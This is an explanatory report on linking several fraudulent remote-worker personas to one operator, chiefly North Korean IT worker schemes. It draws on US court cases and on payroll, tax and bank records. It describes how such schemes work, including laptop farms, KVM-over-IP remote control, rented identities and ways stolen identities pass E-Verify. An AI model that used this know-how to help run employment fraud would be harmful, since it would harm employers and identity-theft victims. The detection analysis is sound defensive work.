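# Detecting one operator behind many remote worker identities

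## How one operator holds many remote jobs

A company can hire, equip and pay a remote worker whom nobody on its staff has ever met. Some people exploit this by holding many remote jobs at once under false names. The best documented cases are the North Korean IT worker schemes, in which teams of programmers, most of them in China, Russia or North Korea, pose as nationals of other countries. They do ordinary software work for foreign companies and pass most of the pay to the North Korean state.

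The *operator* is the person or team that controls several worker identities and collects their pay. A *persona* is one of these identities, whether stolen, borrowed or invented, as presented to an employer. A *facilitator* takes money to lend the operator a name, face, address, bank account or home internet connection. A *linking signal* is an observation that is more likely when two personas share an operator than when they do not, such as both personas' wages going to the same bank account.

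In a March 2026 press release, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, the U.S. Treasury put the revenue of North Korean (DPRK) IT worker schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions, estimated $350–800 million for the same year. It also counted 1,000 to 2,000 workers outside North Korea in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 inside. At the average earnings the team gives, about $10,000 a month, even 3,200 workers would bring in only $384 million a year. The higher revenue figures would require better-paid workers or more of them, and UN experts in 2023 thought there might be as many as 10,000 abroad.

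On 31 July 2026, eleven governments issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the signatories as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Most of the evidence concerns North Korea, as might be expected given this official attention. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a notice of 13 October, calls North Korea the only state that puts national-level resources into this kind of fraud. The FBI bases this claim on its own investigations, however, so it may partly reflect where the bureau has looked most. A private gang running six personas from an apartment would need much the same help and leave much the same traces.

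### Three situations that look alike

Employers tend to ask whether a worker is who they claim to be. Identity proofing is meant to answer that by checking that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the person presenting it. Whether several workers are the same operator is a separate question. An American who rents out their name can pass every check with genuine papers and the right face while an operator abroad does that job and five others. A lone impostor with one job and a stolen name fails the identity check, but there are no other workers to link them to.

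Linking only makes sense where one operator runs several personas. Two other situations resemble this from an employer's side of the screen.

In one arrangement, several people work a single persona. *Code Names, Fake Personas, and Iranian Recruits* (2026), a study of internal documents by the security company Flare, gives an example. A North Korean worker with the code name Sea kept up the LinkedIn profile of "Jack Long", an invented American programmer, and sent more than 100 applications a day in his name. When a company called back, a developer in Iran named Hasan answered as Long. Sea had rewritten the résumé to match Hasan's real skills. An employer who noticed that two people were behind Jack Long would have learned that the persona was false, but would not yet have learned anything about Sea's other personas.

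In the remaining situation, people honestly hold several jobs under their own names. Many people do this. In July 2026, 5.5 percent of employed Americans had more than one job, according to the Richmond Fed's *How Prevalent Is Holding Multiple Jobs in the Postpandemic Labor Market?*. Two full-time jobs are much rarer. According to USAFacts' *How many people have multiple jobs?*, an average of 8.73 million people held multiple jobs in 2025, and 4.8 percent of them, roughly 420,000, had two full-time positions. An employer may well object. Fortune (2025) quotes an employment lawyer who points out that federal law neither forbids nor protects the practice, so a company that finds out can dismiss the worker.

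The honest group matters because of the base rate, the share of workers (or pairs of workers) for whom a suspicion is true before anyone looks at the signals. The 420,000 cover every occupation, and only some of them work remotely, but the MSMT counts at most about 3,200 North Korean workers. A test that only detects people who split their day between two full-time employers would therefore mostly catch people using their real names.

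### One job from start to finish

Suppose an operator wants to place a persona called Paul Weaver as a developer at an American insurer. Weaver and the insurer are fictitious, but investigators have documented each step that follows.

Operators create identities in bulk, buy them, or rent real people's accounts. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a cell with nine active members in two Chinese cities, which invited McKenzie to its chat workspaces. The cell kept a shared workbook of about 1,200 staged identities, sorted by country. All were women with birth years from 1995 to 1998, and the birthdays had been generated hundreds of rows ahead of the names. Another tab held the real identification numbers, bank details and credit scores of three American women. *People, Process, Personas*, by the US security firm Nisos, traces a different cell that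 paid brokers between $20 and $200 an item for identity packages and accounts, then opened new email and LinkedIn accounts in those names. The FBI has also seen operators rent a facilitator's own networking account, which had years of genuine history. Opening several accounts with one identification document links them directly, and the governments behind the July alert list this as a warning sign. Identities made in bulk may also share patterns, such as the narrow range of birth years in the first cell's workbook.

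The operator then applies for jobs in large numbers. The cell that Nisos followed had 22 operatives with one to four personas each. Between December 2024 and September 2025 they sent at least 166,893 applications and received at least 76 job offers, or about one offer for every 2,200 applications. According to the FBI, operators also pay freelancers, often in South Asia or West Africa, to fill in the forms. Weaver also needs references, and the operator can use other personas as referees, which links them by name. Nisos' operatives vouched for one another through their personas, and some personas served as references or emergency contacts for several candidates. The MSMT describes one worker who ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States in late 2024 and had some of them recommend others. An employer learns little from the referees on one application, but someone with fifty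 applications can use them to map the network.

Interviews require someone who speaks good English, so many cells employ a *caller*, who attends interviews and meetings as the persona while others do the technical work. A caller can be a member of the cell or an outsider. McKenzie's account follows a member called Jasmine, a recruit with no technical skills or interview experience whom the cell put in front of a client's chief executive within days. The account is one researcher's reading of chat logs, but Flare found the same division of labour in documents from other cells. Flare also recovered a letter offering a caller $500 a month at first and $2,700 after a placement. A caller's face and voice may be recorded, and if the same caller speaks for Weaver and two other personas, the recordings connect the three. If the cell changes callers between meetings, the recordings only show that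 Weaver is a false identity.

Weaver gets the job. The insurer now wants a drug test, a signed employment form and an address for the laptop, and a facilitator in the United States supplies all of them. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* (2026), which draws on workers' own files, describes such helpers taking the tests, completing the paperwork, receiving the computers and giving their bank and tax details. (The two teams call these people "collaborators" and use "facilitator" for staff inside the cell, so the word needs care from one source to the next.)

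The facilitator plugs in the laptop and leaves it running. A *laptop farm* is a place, often a private home, where several employers' laptops run this way while being controlled from elsewhere. The operator reaches the machine through remote desktop software or through a *KVM-over-IP device*, a small box that passes a computer's keyboard, video and mouse signals over the internet without any software installed on the computer. Either way, the laptop stays on one household's internet connection, at an address the insurer's shipping department has on file. The FBI reports that operators now keep more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less when one is shut down. A September 2026 operation in Texas fits this pattern, with more than 40 homes raided and 187 laptops and other devices seized, fewer than five per home (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible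 for $3 million*).

The person who writes Weaver's code varies. Nisos found three arrangements in a single cell. In some jobs a US-based facilitator attended the meetings while the operative did the work, and the two probably split the pay equally. In others the operative did everything, or was the public face while an outside freelancer did the work. The FBI says such freelancers usually live in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or nearby countries and receive a fraction of the salary. AI chatbots now do part of the work too.

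This is probably the step where the arrangement matters most for linking. An operative who works three personas alone shows all three employers the same typing rhythm and has to divide one set of waking hours among them. Timesheets that Flare and IBM X-Force recovered rank workers by time logged, and two of those workers averaged roughly 11 and 14 hours a day. When a freelancer does the work, the insurer's logs record the habits of someone who may know nothing of the operator's other jobs.

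Weaver's salary usually goes to an account in someone else's name. According to the joint alert that the FBI published, the account holder forwards the money abroad and keeps a share as a fee. The money often then passes into cryptocurrency. The U.S. Treasury sanctioned a Vietnamese company director who, by its account, converted about $2.5 million for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, some of it IT workers' earnings. The FBI estimates that the state takes 85–90 percent of the revenue, and the MSMT reports that workers may keep as little as 5–10 percent of their gross income. The MSMT also describes a quota of at least $10,000 a month for each worker, with top earners reaching $100,000. Very few salaried programming jobs pay that much, which helps explain why operators want several personas. The insurer's payroll office knows which account receives the salary, but only banks and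 investigators can see where the money goes next.

The job often ends with a dismissal. Colleagues notice weak work, the insurer lets Weaver go, and the facilitator posts the laptop back, but the operator still has the other personas.

### What one confirmed case can expose

If an employer treats Weaver as a lone impostor and removes only that persona, the same operator may soon apply again. Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a briefing by employment and security lawyers, warn that dismissed operatives reapply under new names, with experience tailored to the job they have just lost. They advise companies to watch for shipping addresses, bank details, contact data and work samples that recur from earlier incidents. The MSMT adds that fired workers used to recommend their other personas to the company that had fired them. What the insurer knows about Weaver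 can therefore help it screen later applicants, provided somebody keeps the information and compares it with new applications.

Investigating one worker can sometimes expose a whole network. According to Slashdot's *How One Company Finally Exposed North Korea's Massive Remote Workers Scam*, a digest of an NBC News investigation, Nisos knowingly hired a suspicious applicant, sent him a laptop and watched him. In about three months, it uncovered an apparent network of at least 20 operatives. Few employers have the skill or legal cover to attempt this kind of surveillance of a known suspect.

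Comparing candidates across companies is another way to detect linked identities. CyberScoop reports that researchers at Okta, which sells login software, connected more than 130 identities to over 6,500 job interviews at about 5,000 companies over four years. That averages about 50 interviews per identity but only 1.3 per company, so the typical employer met one or two of these candidates and had no others to compare them with.

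Comparing identities can only work if the operator has used something more than once. This suggests the hypothesis that links exist only where the operator must reuse something scarce. Scarce resources include people willing to appear on camera, homes that will host a laptop, machines, believable bank accounts, sound documents and hours in the day. Email addresses, résumés and computer-made portraits cost almost nothing, so an operator can produce new ones for every persona.

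Prices are a rough guide to what is scarcest. An identity package costs at most a few hundred dollars, a caller costs a few thousand a month, and an American who fronts the job takes perhaps half the salary. These figures come from different cells, so the order is more reliable than the amounts. The order implies that stolen papers are easier to replace than a cooperative person with a house.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a signal links two personas. It is the probability of seeing the signal if they share an operator, divided by the probability if they do not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 in 100 pairs of personas with a common operator are paid into the same bank account, compared with 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs. The ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.0001, or 4,000. If 60 in 100 linked pairs use the same email provider and 50 in 100 unrelated pairs do too, the ratio is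 only 1.2, so a shared provider is very weak evidence of a common operator.

A scarce resource shared by several personas can also mislead, because it may belong to a supplier with many customers. The MSMT describes a North Korean banker in Shenyang, China, who processed nearly $4 million in card payments in late 2023, some of it for an IT worker under one bureau of the Munitions Industry Department. In January 2025 he helped launder the earnings of an IT company under a different bureau. Linking personas through his cards would have grouped two teams that, as far as the published record shows, shared only this banker.

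## What US court cases reveal about how clusters were found

Some of the most detailed accounts of these clusters come from American prosecutors, because search warrants let their investigators read facilitators' messages and count the laptops in their homes. Most of the evidence comes from six cases, whose defendants are Christina Chapman in Arizona; Matthew Knoot in Nashville; Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang in New Jersey; Erick Ntekereze Prince, Emanuel Ashtor and three others; Oleksandr Didenko in Kyiv; and fourteen people whom prosecutors in Ohio charged in October 2026. Knoot's laptop farm used a single stolen identity. In the other five cases, several personas shared something, usually a facilitator, but a shared facilitator does not prove a shared operator.

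Chapman and Didenko pleaded guilty, Kejia Wang agreed to do so, and judges have sentenced all three, along with Knoot, Prince and Zhenxing Wang. The claims about Ashtor, the Ohio defendants and the accused workers abroad are untested allegations, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side.

### One house, many names

Chapman ran a laptop farm in her home in Litchfield Park. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she stored each laptop with a note naming its employer and persona. Agents who searched the house in October 2023 seized more than 90 laptops and found the cluster already labelled. She had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Employers also paid some of the personas' wages directly into her bank accounts.

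The notes show that dozens of stolen identities, 68 by the final count, depended on one woman, but not how many operators used them. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue* (2024), published when the indictment was unsealed, mentioned seized wages that more than 19 overseas workers had earned. If at least 20 workers used the 68 identities without sharing any, each had at most 3.4 personas on average. It is unclear from the official releases whether these workers formed one team or several using the same house.

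Prosecutors' totals also changed during the case. They began at more than 60 identities and $6.8 million. At Chapman's plea in February 2025, the Justice Department put them at more than 70 identities and $17.1 million, and at sentencing the identity count was 68. Totals in newer indictments may change just as much. According to the plea announcement, Chapman's workers often got their jobs through staffing agencies. An agency that placed several of them could have compared their files, whereas each client company may have seen only one contractor.

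Knoot's laptop farm differed in using a single stolen identity. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes laptops from different companies arriving at his Nashville homes, all addressed to "Andrew M.", while a North Korean in China did the work. At least four companies employed workers through the farm. Because the jobs shared one name, there was no second persona to find. Any two of these employers that compared names would have found the overlap, but it would have looked like an ordinary American holding two jobs. They would still have needed to learn that the person working as Andrew M. was not in Nashville.

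### What each party could see in the Wang case

The Justice Department's (2025) Massachusetts indictment of Zhenxing Wang covers individual personas from application to dismissal, so readers can compare what an employer could have noticed with what investigators found later. The allegations about his eight co-defendants are unproven, as all eight are still at large.

Kejia Wang managed the American side. Prosecutors allege that hundreds of packages in false or stolen names reached his New Jersey home between June 2022 and June 2024. He passed many of the laptops to other facilitators, whom he paid by bank transfer. Most of his 19 transfers to a host in New York carried notes such as "NY November Laptops", and most of the 22 to a host in California mentioned "CA laptops". The two homes shared no address, name or internet connection, so an employer's records could not have linked them, but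 the payment notes did.

The personas also claimed to work for software companies that the Wangs had registered at their own homes. These firms relied on a small set of shared accounts. The websites of all three main firms were registered through one alleged conspirator's account with a domain registrar, and two of the sites were hosted on the same rented server. Several employers paid wages into the firms' accounts, including about $2.1 million into a single account held by Zhenxing Wang's company.

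Another shared account is probably more closely linked to the people who chose the identities. In May 2021 a conspirator allegedly registered with an online background-check service. Over the next two years the group used that account to look up more than 700 Americans, including 39 whose identities it later used, nearly half of the 80 or more in the case. Only the service could see this pattern, and a customer who looks up hundreds of strangers might equally be a recruiter.

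Company C, a Californian defence contractor, employed three of the personas at once and paid them about $77,000 in total. "Lan Duc N." and "William D." applied on the same day in December 2023, and "Christopher M." applied six weeks later. Their laptops went to homes in New Jersey, New York and California. A trading company in Shenyang held the account that received William D.'s pay, and unidentified conspirators held the accounts that received the others' pay. The company's shipping and payroll records may therefore have shown no overlap between the three.

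Each worker's file contained contradictions. William D. claimed to live in Georgia, swore on his employment form that he lived in California, and had his laptop sent to New York. Christopher M. also claimed Georgia but supplied a fake Californian driver's licence. Lan Duc N. claimed California and gave a New Jersey delivery address. Such contradictions mainly help show whether a worker is who they claim to be. They are weaker evidence that the three were linked, since many honest people move house or have parcels sent to relatives.

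Someone may nevertheless have connected the three personas. An overseas worker downloaded files through Lan Duc N.'s laptop, some of them under military export controls, until about 2 April 2024. Company C dismissed Christopher M. on 3 April, and wages for all three personas stopped by about 4 April. The timing suggests that the company, or investigators who had contacted it, identified all three within days. Prosecutors do not explain who identified them or what clue they used.

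Lan Duc N. might have been easier to catch if companies had compared information. The same persona, with the same nickname "Jason", had worked for a Massachusetts semiconductor distributor until late November 2023, and the distributor's laptop had also gone to Kejia Wang's home. He applied to Company C two weeks after the distributor's last payment. If the distributor had recognised the fraud and shared the delivery address, Company C could have matched it before shipping anything.

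The persona "Wandee C." lasted even longer. An online media company dismissed it in September 2022, but a year later another company was paying wages in the same name into an account of Kejia Wang's firm, Tony WKJ. When an employee of the payment service asked why, Wang falsely replied that his firm had hired the engineer and then lent him out. The account went on receiving money from employers for almost eleven more months. Wang's answer was plausible because genuine staffing firms do collect payment for workers they place elsewhere. For the same reason, a business account shared by several workers is weaker evidence than a shared personal account.

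A separate indictment in Atlanta, which the Justice Department announced in June 2025, includes an example of one persona vouching for another. A Serbian company allegedly hired "Peter Xiao" because its employee "Bryan Cho" recommended him. Prosecutors say both were North Koreans from a team that had worked together in the United Arab Emirates. The company had a record of the referral, but a referral alone would not have looked suspicious.

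### Firms and marketplaces with many customers

Prince ran a company called Taggcar, which supplied "certified" IT workers to American employers while he kept the workers' laptops at homes in New York. Ashtor allegedly hosted other laptops in North Carolina. In one example from the indictment, reported by The Hacker News (2025), a North Korean named Jin applied for a $120,000 job in 2021. He used the identity of a Mexican man, with the man's consent, and one of Prince's residential addresses in New York.

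The case covers at least 64 employers, but investigators traced money from only ten. The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* puts the total at $866,255, most of which passed through one Chinese bank account. That account is evidence about those ten employers, so the connection to the other 54 or more must rest on something else, such as the two hosts or Taggcar. Prince's part involved at least three North Korean workers.

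Didenko's website, Upworksell, sold remote workers accounts on freelance job platforms and payment services in other people's names, whereas the others mostly used such accounts themselves. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*, the FBI agent Booth linked him to the site through its contact email, which had a recovery address and phone number that Didenko had also given on a 2023 American visa application. A court-authorised search of his email then turned up a spreadsheet of about 871 identities and the accounts attached to each. Folders held photographs of people posing with an identity document and a handwritten date, from which Booth inferred that many of them had probably taken part knowingly.

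The spreadsheet ties 871 identities to a seller but does not group them by buyer. Didenko's chat messages sometimes do. A buyer whom Booth calls Customer-2 had a laptop sent to a host in Virginia in September 2023 and asked in October to send another. Didenko proposed a different address, in Tennessee. An employer could not have linked the two computers by address, but the same customer had arranged both. These few messages are better evidence of a common operator than the whole spreadsheet, although Customer-2 could have been buying on behalf of several workers.

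In autumn 2023, a customer who disliked the service at Didenko's Virginia laptop farm had him send a computer to Chapman's house in Arizona, according to the Justice Department. Officials took this as a sign that the cells were connected. It does show that a customer could move between suppliers, but merging every identity that had passed through either supplier would have wrongly attributed more than 900 identities to one operator. Grouping two North Korean teams because they used the same banker would be the same mistake.

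### Ohio and Texas

The Ohio indictment, still unproven, centres on a resident of the state whom prosecutors have not charged. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports that he allegedly kept about two dozen company laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. One of the two arrested Americans, Michael James Bostelle, allegedly lent his name and a fraudulent driver's licence for a job. The other, Juan Cecilio Pena Carrillo, allegedly hosted laptops under various names and received about $190,000 from five employers. The uncharged man allegedly recruited Bostelle and ran a shell company for the scheme, which would make him the link between several of the personas, much as Kejia Wang was in New Jersey.

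On the same day, the Justice Department (2026) announced Operation Lonestar Roundup, the September searches of more than 40 Texas homes. The department did not answer when Greig asked whether the searches and the indictment were connected. The 70 employers in the Ohio case and the 187 devices from Texas may therefore belong to separate clusters, so the two figures should not be combined.

The announcement also listed eleven email accounts that North Korean workers had allegedly used and advised employers to check for them. The list may do little to stop the next application, since new accounts are easy to create. It is more useful for searching old records. A company that finds two of the addresses among its past applicants has reason to review both files together, even though the announcement does not attribute all eleven accounts to one operator.

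Officials also give private monitoring the clearest credit in the Texas case. The FBI called coordination with the private sector central to the operation, and the security firm CrowdStrike, which monitors its customers' networks for these workers, assisted. Neither has published how many of the homes were found that way. CrowdStrike expects the raids to have only a limited effect, mostly in the area where they took place.

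### The figures side by side

| Case | Identities | Employers | Devices | Money | Sentence or status | What tied the personas together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 68 | 309 US, 2 foreign | 90+ laptops seized, 49 devices shipped abroad | More than $17 million | 102 months | One home, with notes matching laptops to personas | IRS |
| Knoot | 1 | At least 4 | Not stated | More than $250,000 | 18 months | One stolen name, one host | Justice Department |
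| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 80+ | 100+ | 70+ laptops and remote-access devices | At least $5 million | 108 and 92 months; eight co-defendants at large | One US manager, shell companies, a background-check account | Justice Department, National Law Review |
| Prince, Ashtor and others | Not stated | At least 64 | Not stated | More than $943,000 | Prince 18 months; in May 2026 Ashtor awaited trial, one man awaited extradition and two were fugitives | A staffing company, hosts' homes, one Chinese bank account | Justice Department |
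| Didenko | Up to 871 | 40 | About 79 computers | At least $1.4 million to forfeit | 60 months | One identity marketplace | Justice Department, IRS |
| Ohio indictment (allegations) | 25+ | 70+ | About two dozen laptops with one host | About $3 million | 14 charged, 2 arrested | An uncharged facilitator and his shell company | Justice Department, Otto |
| Texas searches | Not stated | Not stated | About 187 | Not stated | 40+ homes searched | Suspected laptop farms; a list of email accounts | Justice Department |

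The money column mixes wages, revenue and an agreed forfeiture, so it gives only a rough idea of size.

Chapman's workers used each identity at between four and five companies on average, so employers that pooled names might have noticed the repetition. In the Wang case, the average was not much more than one company per identity, so comparing names would have caught far less, and comparing delivery addresses and bank accounts would have been more useful.

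Seizures have also become smaller per site. Agents took more than 90 laptops from Chapman's house in 2023. A year later, eight searches in the Wang investigation produced more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices, or about nine per site. In June 2025 the FBI seized about 137 laptops from 21 sites in 14 states, or six to seven per site, and in Texas the average fell below five. The FBI has reported a shift to smaller farms, which may explain the fall, but different counting rules and empty houses among the suspected farms could also explain it. If the trend is real, each raid will expose fewer personas, and a shared address will connect fewer of them.

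### What the record cannot show

Judges have mostly sentenced facilitators. When Knoot and Prince were sentenced in May 2026, the Justice Department counted them as the seventh and eighth US-based "laptop farmers" sentenced in five months. Chapman's indictment listed her three unidentified co-defendants as John Does, and the affidavit identifies Didenko's customers only by number. Prosecutors have also charged workers, including fourteen North Koreans whom the Justice Department (2024) indicted in St. Louis in December 2024 over work between 2017 and 2023. But if a defendant never reaches court, the claim about which personas they ran is never tested there. The convictions are therefore much better evidence of which personas shared a facilitator than of which shared an operator.

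Redacted names hide some possible links between cases from the public, though investigators can check the full names. An "Andrew M." appears among the 39 stolen identities in the Wang indictment and also on Knoot's laptops. If both are the same victim, that would connect a worker in the Nashville farm with a network in New Jersey. But many Americans share that first name and initial, so they may be different people.

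The releases announcing the six cases also leave out the order of discovery. They describe what agents found in searches but not the clue that led to the first search. Booth wrote that his affidavit did not include everything he or others knew, because an affidavit only has to justify a warrant. Press reports tie a worker Amazon caught to Chapman's farm, but the official releases name no employers. Nobody has published how many clusters were found through a facilitator, a tip, a bank or an employer's own monitoring.

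In one recent case, an employer discovered the deception. John Allen Kurrle Jr., a defence contractor employee with a top secret clearance, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to letting others apply for jobs in his name. *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026) reports that his co-conspirators made at least 88 applications and received nine offers. That is about one offer per ten applications, compared with one per 2,200 in the cell that Nisos followed, and the genuine clearance probably helped. During a video call to check eligibility, one company noticed that the person on screen did not match Kurrle's age or appearance, and ended the job.

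The company had found a false worker, but it could not see the other eight offers or that Kurrle had also used a third person's identity without consent. Researchers had already flagged Kurrle as a possible facilitator, but one of them, Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX, was unsure until recently whether Kurrle was a participant or a victim. The wider connections emerged through the criminal case.

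Court cases can distort how strong a signal appears, because clusters that keep many laptops in one house are easier to find and are probably overrepresented. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 100 clusters keep all their laptops in one house and the other 50 use a separate host for each persona. If investigators find 20 of the first group and 2 of the second, 91 percent of the clusters in court records (20 of 22) would have a shared house, although the true share is 50 percent. Separate hosts would look rare mainly because they help clusters avoid detection.

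Court cases also help estimate only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. They give some idea, however distorted, of how often personas with a common operator share a house or an account, but not of how often separate people do. Couples, flatmates and relatives can all receive laptops from different employers at one address, and prosecutors have no reason to count them. The rate for separate people has to come from records of ordinary employees.

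## Payroll, tax and bank records

Payroll holds the same details for every worker, so an employer can use its own records to learn how often ordinary colleagues share a bank account. Operators also find payroll hard to avoid, because they take the jobs to collect the wages.

### What a payroll system holds

In the fictitious example, the insurer's developer, Paul Weaver, has to give his legal name, home address and Social Security number, the nine-digit number US authorities use to track a person's wages and taxes, before his first payday. He also fills in a W-4, the form employers use to work out how much income tax to withhold, and gives a bank routing number and account number. The payroll system stores these details and usually a dated history of changes. Early the next year, the insurer reports his wages under his name and Social Security number to the Social Security Administration,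 which shares them with the IRS, the federal tax authority.

These records allow four comparisons, and different parties are able to make them.

| Comparison | Who can make it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Several workers' pay goes into one account | The employer or staffing agency, for its own workers; a payroll provider, across its clients; the bank that holds the account | Different personas |
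| A worker changes accounts soon after hiring, or often | The employer, staffing agency or payroll provider | Different personas, but only if the accounts or the dates coincide |
| One tax number appears at several employers | A payroll provider, an income database, the tax and social security authorities | Jobs held by one persona |
| The authorities hold wage records for someone who never earned the money | The identity theft victim, then the authorities | Jobs held under one stolen identity |

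Bank accounts can tie Weaver to a persona with another name, while tax numbers mostly help show whether he is who he claims to be.

### Several workers, one account

In July 2025 the FBI advised companies to compare the payment accounts of all their employees and flag any with matching bank details or similar supporting documents. An employer can find matching bank details just by sorting its payroll by routing and account number.

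Employers pay most American wages through the automated clearing house (ACH), a network for batches of bank transfers. The receiving bank may credit a payment by account number alone, even if the name on it is not the account holder's. Several of Chapman's personas had their wages sent to her accounts, and according to the IRS she also received and forged payroll checks in the stolen names. An employer can ask for a bank letter or a voided check that shows the account holder's name, but these can be forged. The MSMT describes a forger in Pakistan who supplied North Korean workers with bank statements, passports and diplomas.

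Many honest colleagues share a bank account. Suppose a hypothetical company of 5,000 people includes 30 couples with joint accounts and one operator whose two personas share another. A search would find 31 shared accounts, 30 of them innocent. If 28 of the couples have named each other as spouses on benefits forms, the company can rule out those pairs and ask about the other three. A shared home address is a poor reason to rule out a pair, because personas run from the same laptop farm also share an address.

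Prepaid cards can also produce false matches. All cards from one issuer may share a routing number, so a search that ignores the account number would link thousands of strangers. Some payment services give their customers a partner bank's routing number, which makes an account with the service look like an ordinary bank account.

Contractors who work through a firm are harder to judge, because genuine staffing firms also collect several workers' pay in one account, as the Wangs' companies did. The MSMT counted at least two US-registered front companies that North Korean workers had set up since 2024. Workers in China used one to win contracts with a Serbian company and collect the payments at an American bank. An employer can check whether such a firm has other clients, an office and a payroll of its own. If several workers arrive through a new firm with none of these, the shared account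 is stronger evidence of a single operator.

A staffing agency or payroll provider can search more widely than a single employer. For example, the three Wang personas at Company C used different accounts, but a payroll provider that also served their other employers might have found a match if any of those accounts had received wages elsewhere. The provider processes this data on its clients' behalf, though, so it may need their agreement, and perhaps new contracts, to compare one client's workers with another's.

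The bank that holds the account can see wages arriving from several employers under several names, and where the money goes next. *How Banks Can Do More*, an article from the banking industry association ProSight, warns that banks risk breaching the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, if they fail to detect wages on their way to North Korea.

Payment platforms can see similar information about freelancers. According to the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), some operators create a fake client account to give their developer account good ratings, then use the same PayPal account for both. The shared PayPal account is strong evidence that one operator controls both accounts, because a real client has little reason to collect its contractor's money.

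### Accounts that change

The FBI advises employers to watch for workers who change bank accounts often, because banks close accounts that concern them. A single change may only mean that the worker switched banks or moved house. The 2022 guidance adds that a worker may ask for payment to a new account after a platform has shut the old one, and that an account in a different name is particularly suspicious. In such cases, the worker changes accounts because a bank or platform has already detected a problem. The bank may not tell the employer why it closed the account, but payroll records still show the change.

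Account closures disrupt operators. The MSMT reports that payment platforms delayed or blocked North Korean workers' wages in the year before its report. Amnokgang, a North Korean company with IT workers in Russia, had many payments blocked and accounts suspended on Payoneer, a cross-border payment service for freelancers.

An employer should search past as well as present bank details, because one persona's old account may be another's current one. Several personas may also change accounts within days of each other because a bank has closed all of one facilitator's accounts. No published case describes a cluster found through the timing of account changes, so this idea remains untested. A bank merger would also move many honest workers to new accounts in the same week. A sudden change can also come from a criminal who has broken into an employee's payroll login to divert the wages. That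 employee is a victim, and the employer should ask them about the change through a separate channel.

DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* describes North Korean workers who opened several bank accounts from company laptops under names unrelated to the one they worked under, apparently because American banks check where a customer is connecting from and the laptops are in American homes. DTEX's software raises an alert when a worker opens far more accounts than their peers, with a threshold of three standard deviations above normal. The company rates this signal high for catching these workers but only moderate for avoiding false alarms. The names on the new accounts may be the most useful evidence for linking identities, since an employer could compare them with the names of its other workers and past applicants.

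### Tax numbers and the people they belong to

Each Social Security number belongs to one person, so an operator with six stolen identities has six numbers. If one of them appears at four employers, the match links those four jobs to one persona but does not reveal the other five personas. A number may also appear at several employers because its rightful owner has several jobs.

E-Verify, a federal website that checks whether a new worker may legally work in the United States, relies on these numbers. The worker fills in an employment eligibility form and shows documents, and the employer enters the worker's name, date of birth, number and document details. E-Verify compares them with government records and reports a match or a mismatch. For a few kinds of document, it also displays the photograph on file. Federal contractors and employers in some states must use E-Verify, but many other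 employers don't have to.

A stolen identity can pass E-Verify because the record is genuine. The victim exists, is allowed to work in the United States and has a valid Social Security number, and E-Verify checks those facts but not who does the job. A facilitator who lends a name can pass even the photograph check. A match is therefore weak evidence that the named person does the work, but a mismatch is more informative. In May 2024 guidance, the FBI told employers to note E-Verify errors and ask for verification in person or by other reliable means. It also suggested that people use Self Lock, a feature that stops others from using their number in an E-Verify check.

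The authorities behind E-Verify can compare records across employers, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs it, can lock a Social Security number that shows signs of repeated fraud. The Chapman case suggests why this may not be enough. IRS's *Arizona woman pleads guilty in fraud scheme that illegally generated $17 million* reports that the scheme conveyed false information to DHS more than 100 times. If these were employment checks, as seems likely, each of the 70 or so identities had only one or two on average, as many as an honest person who changes jobs would have.

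Victims usually find out later. If a persona starts work in February 2026 under a stolen Social Security number, the employer reports the year's wages by the end of January 2027, and the victim files a tax return that spring without them. The IRS then finds the difference and writes to the victim, perhaps months after the job has ended. In the Chapman case, more than 70 people had false tax liabilities. Fortune (2025) reports that the IRS and the Social Security Administration also continued to monitor victims, and that one victim was refused unemployment benefits because a worker was using their number.

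State agencies have more recent data, because employers report wages every quarter for unemployment insurance. Employers also report new hires to a state directory, usually within 20 days, mainly to help officials collect child support. The government could therefore notice the same Social Security number at several employers within weeks. It would still need a way to distinguish stolen numbers from second jobs and typing errors. Some people without work permits also borrow a number to do an ordinary local job, and they probably far outnumber operators.

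A victim who tells an employer that they never worked there can settle whether the worker's identity was stolen, which the data cannot. The FBI advises anyone who receives a tax form for a job they never held to contact the business as well as the bureau. An employer that takes the call seriously can look up the false worker's account and delivery address, then search its other files for both to find other personas.

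### A database that already finds second jobs

Employers already use this kind of cross-company search for a different purpose. The Work Number is a database of employment and pay run by a subsidiary of Equifax, the American credit reporting company. Employers and large payroll processors supply the data, and employers can also obtain it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page *The Work Number*.

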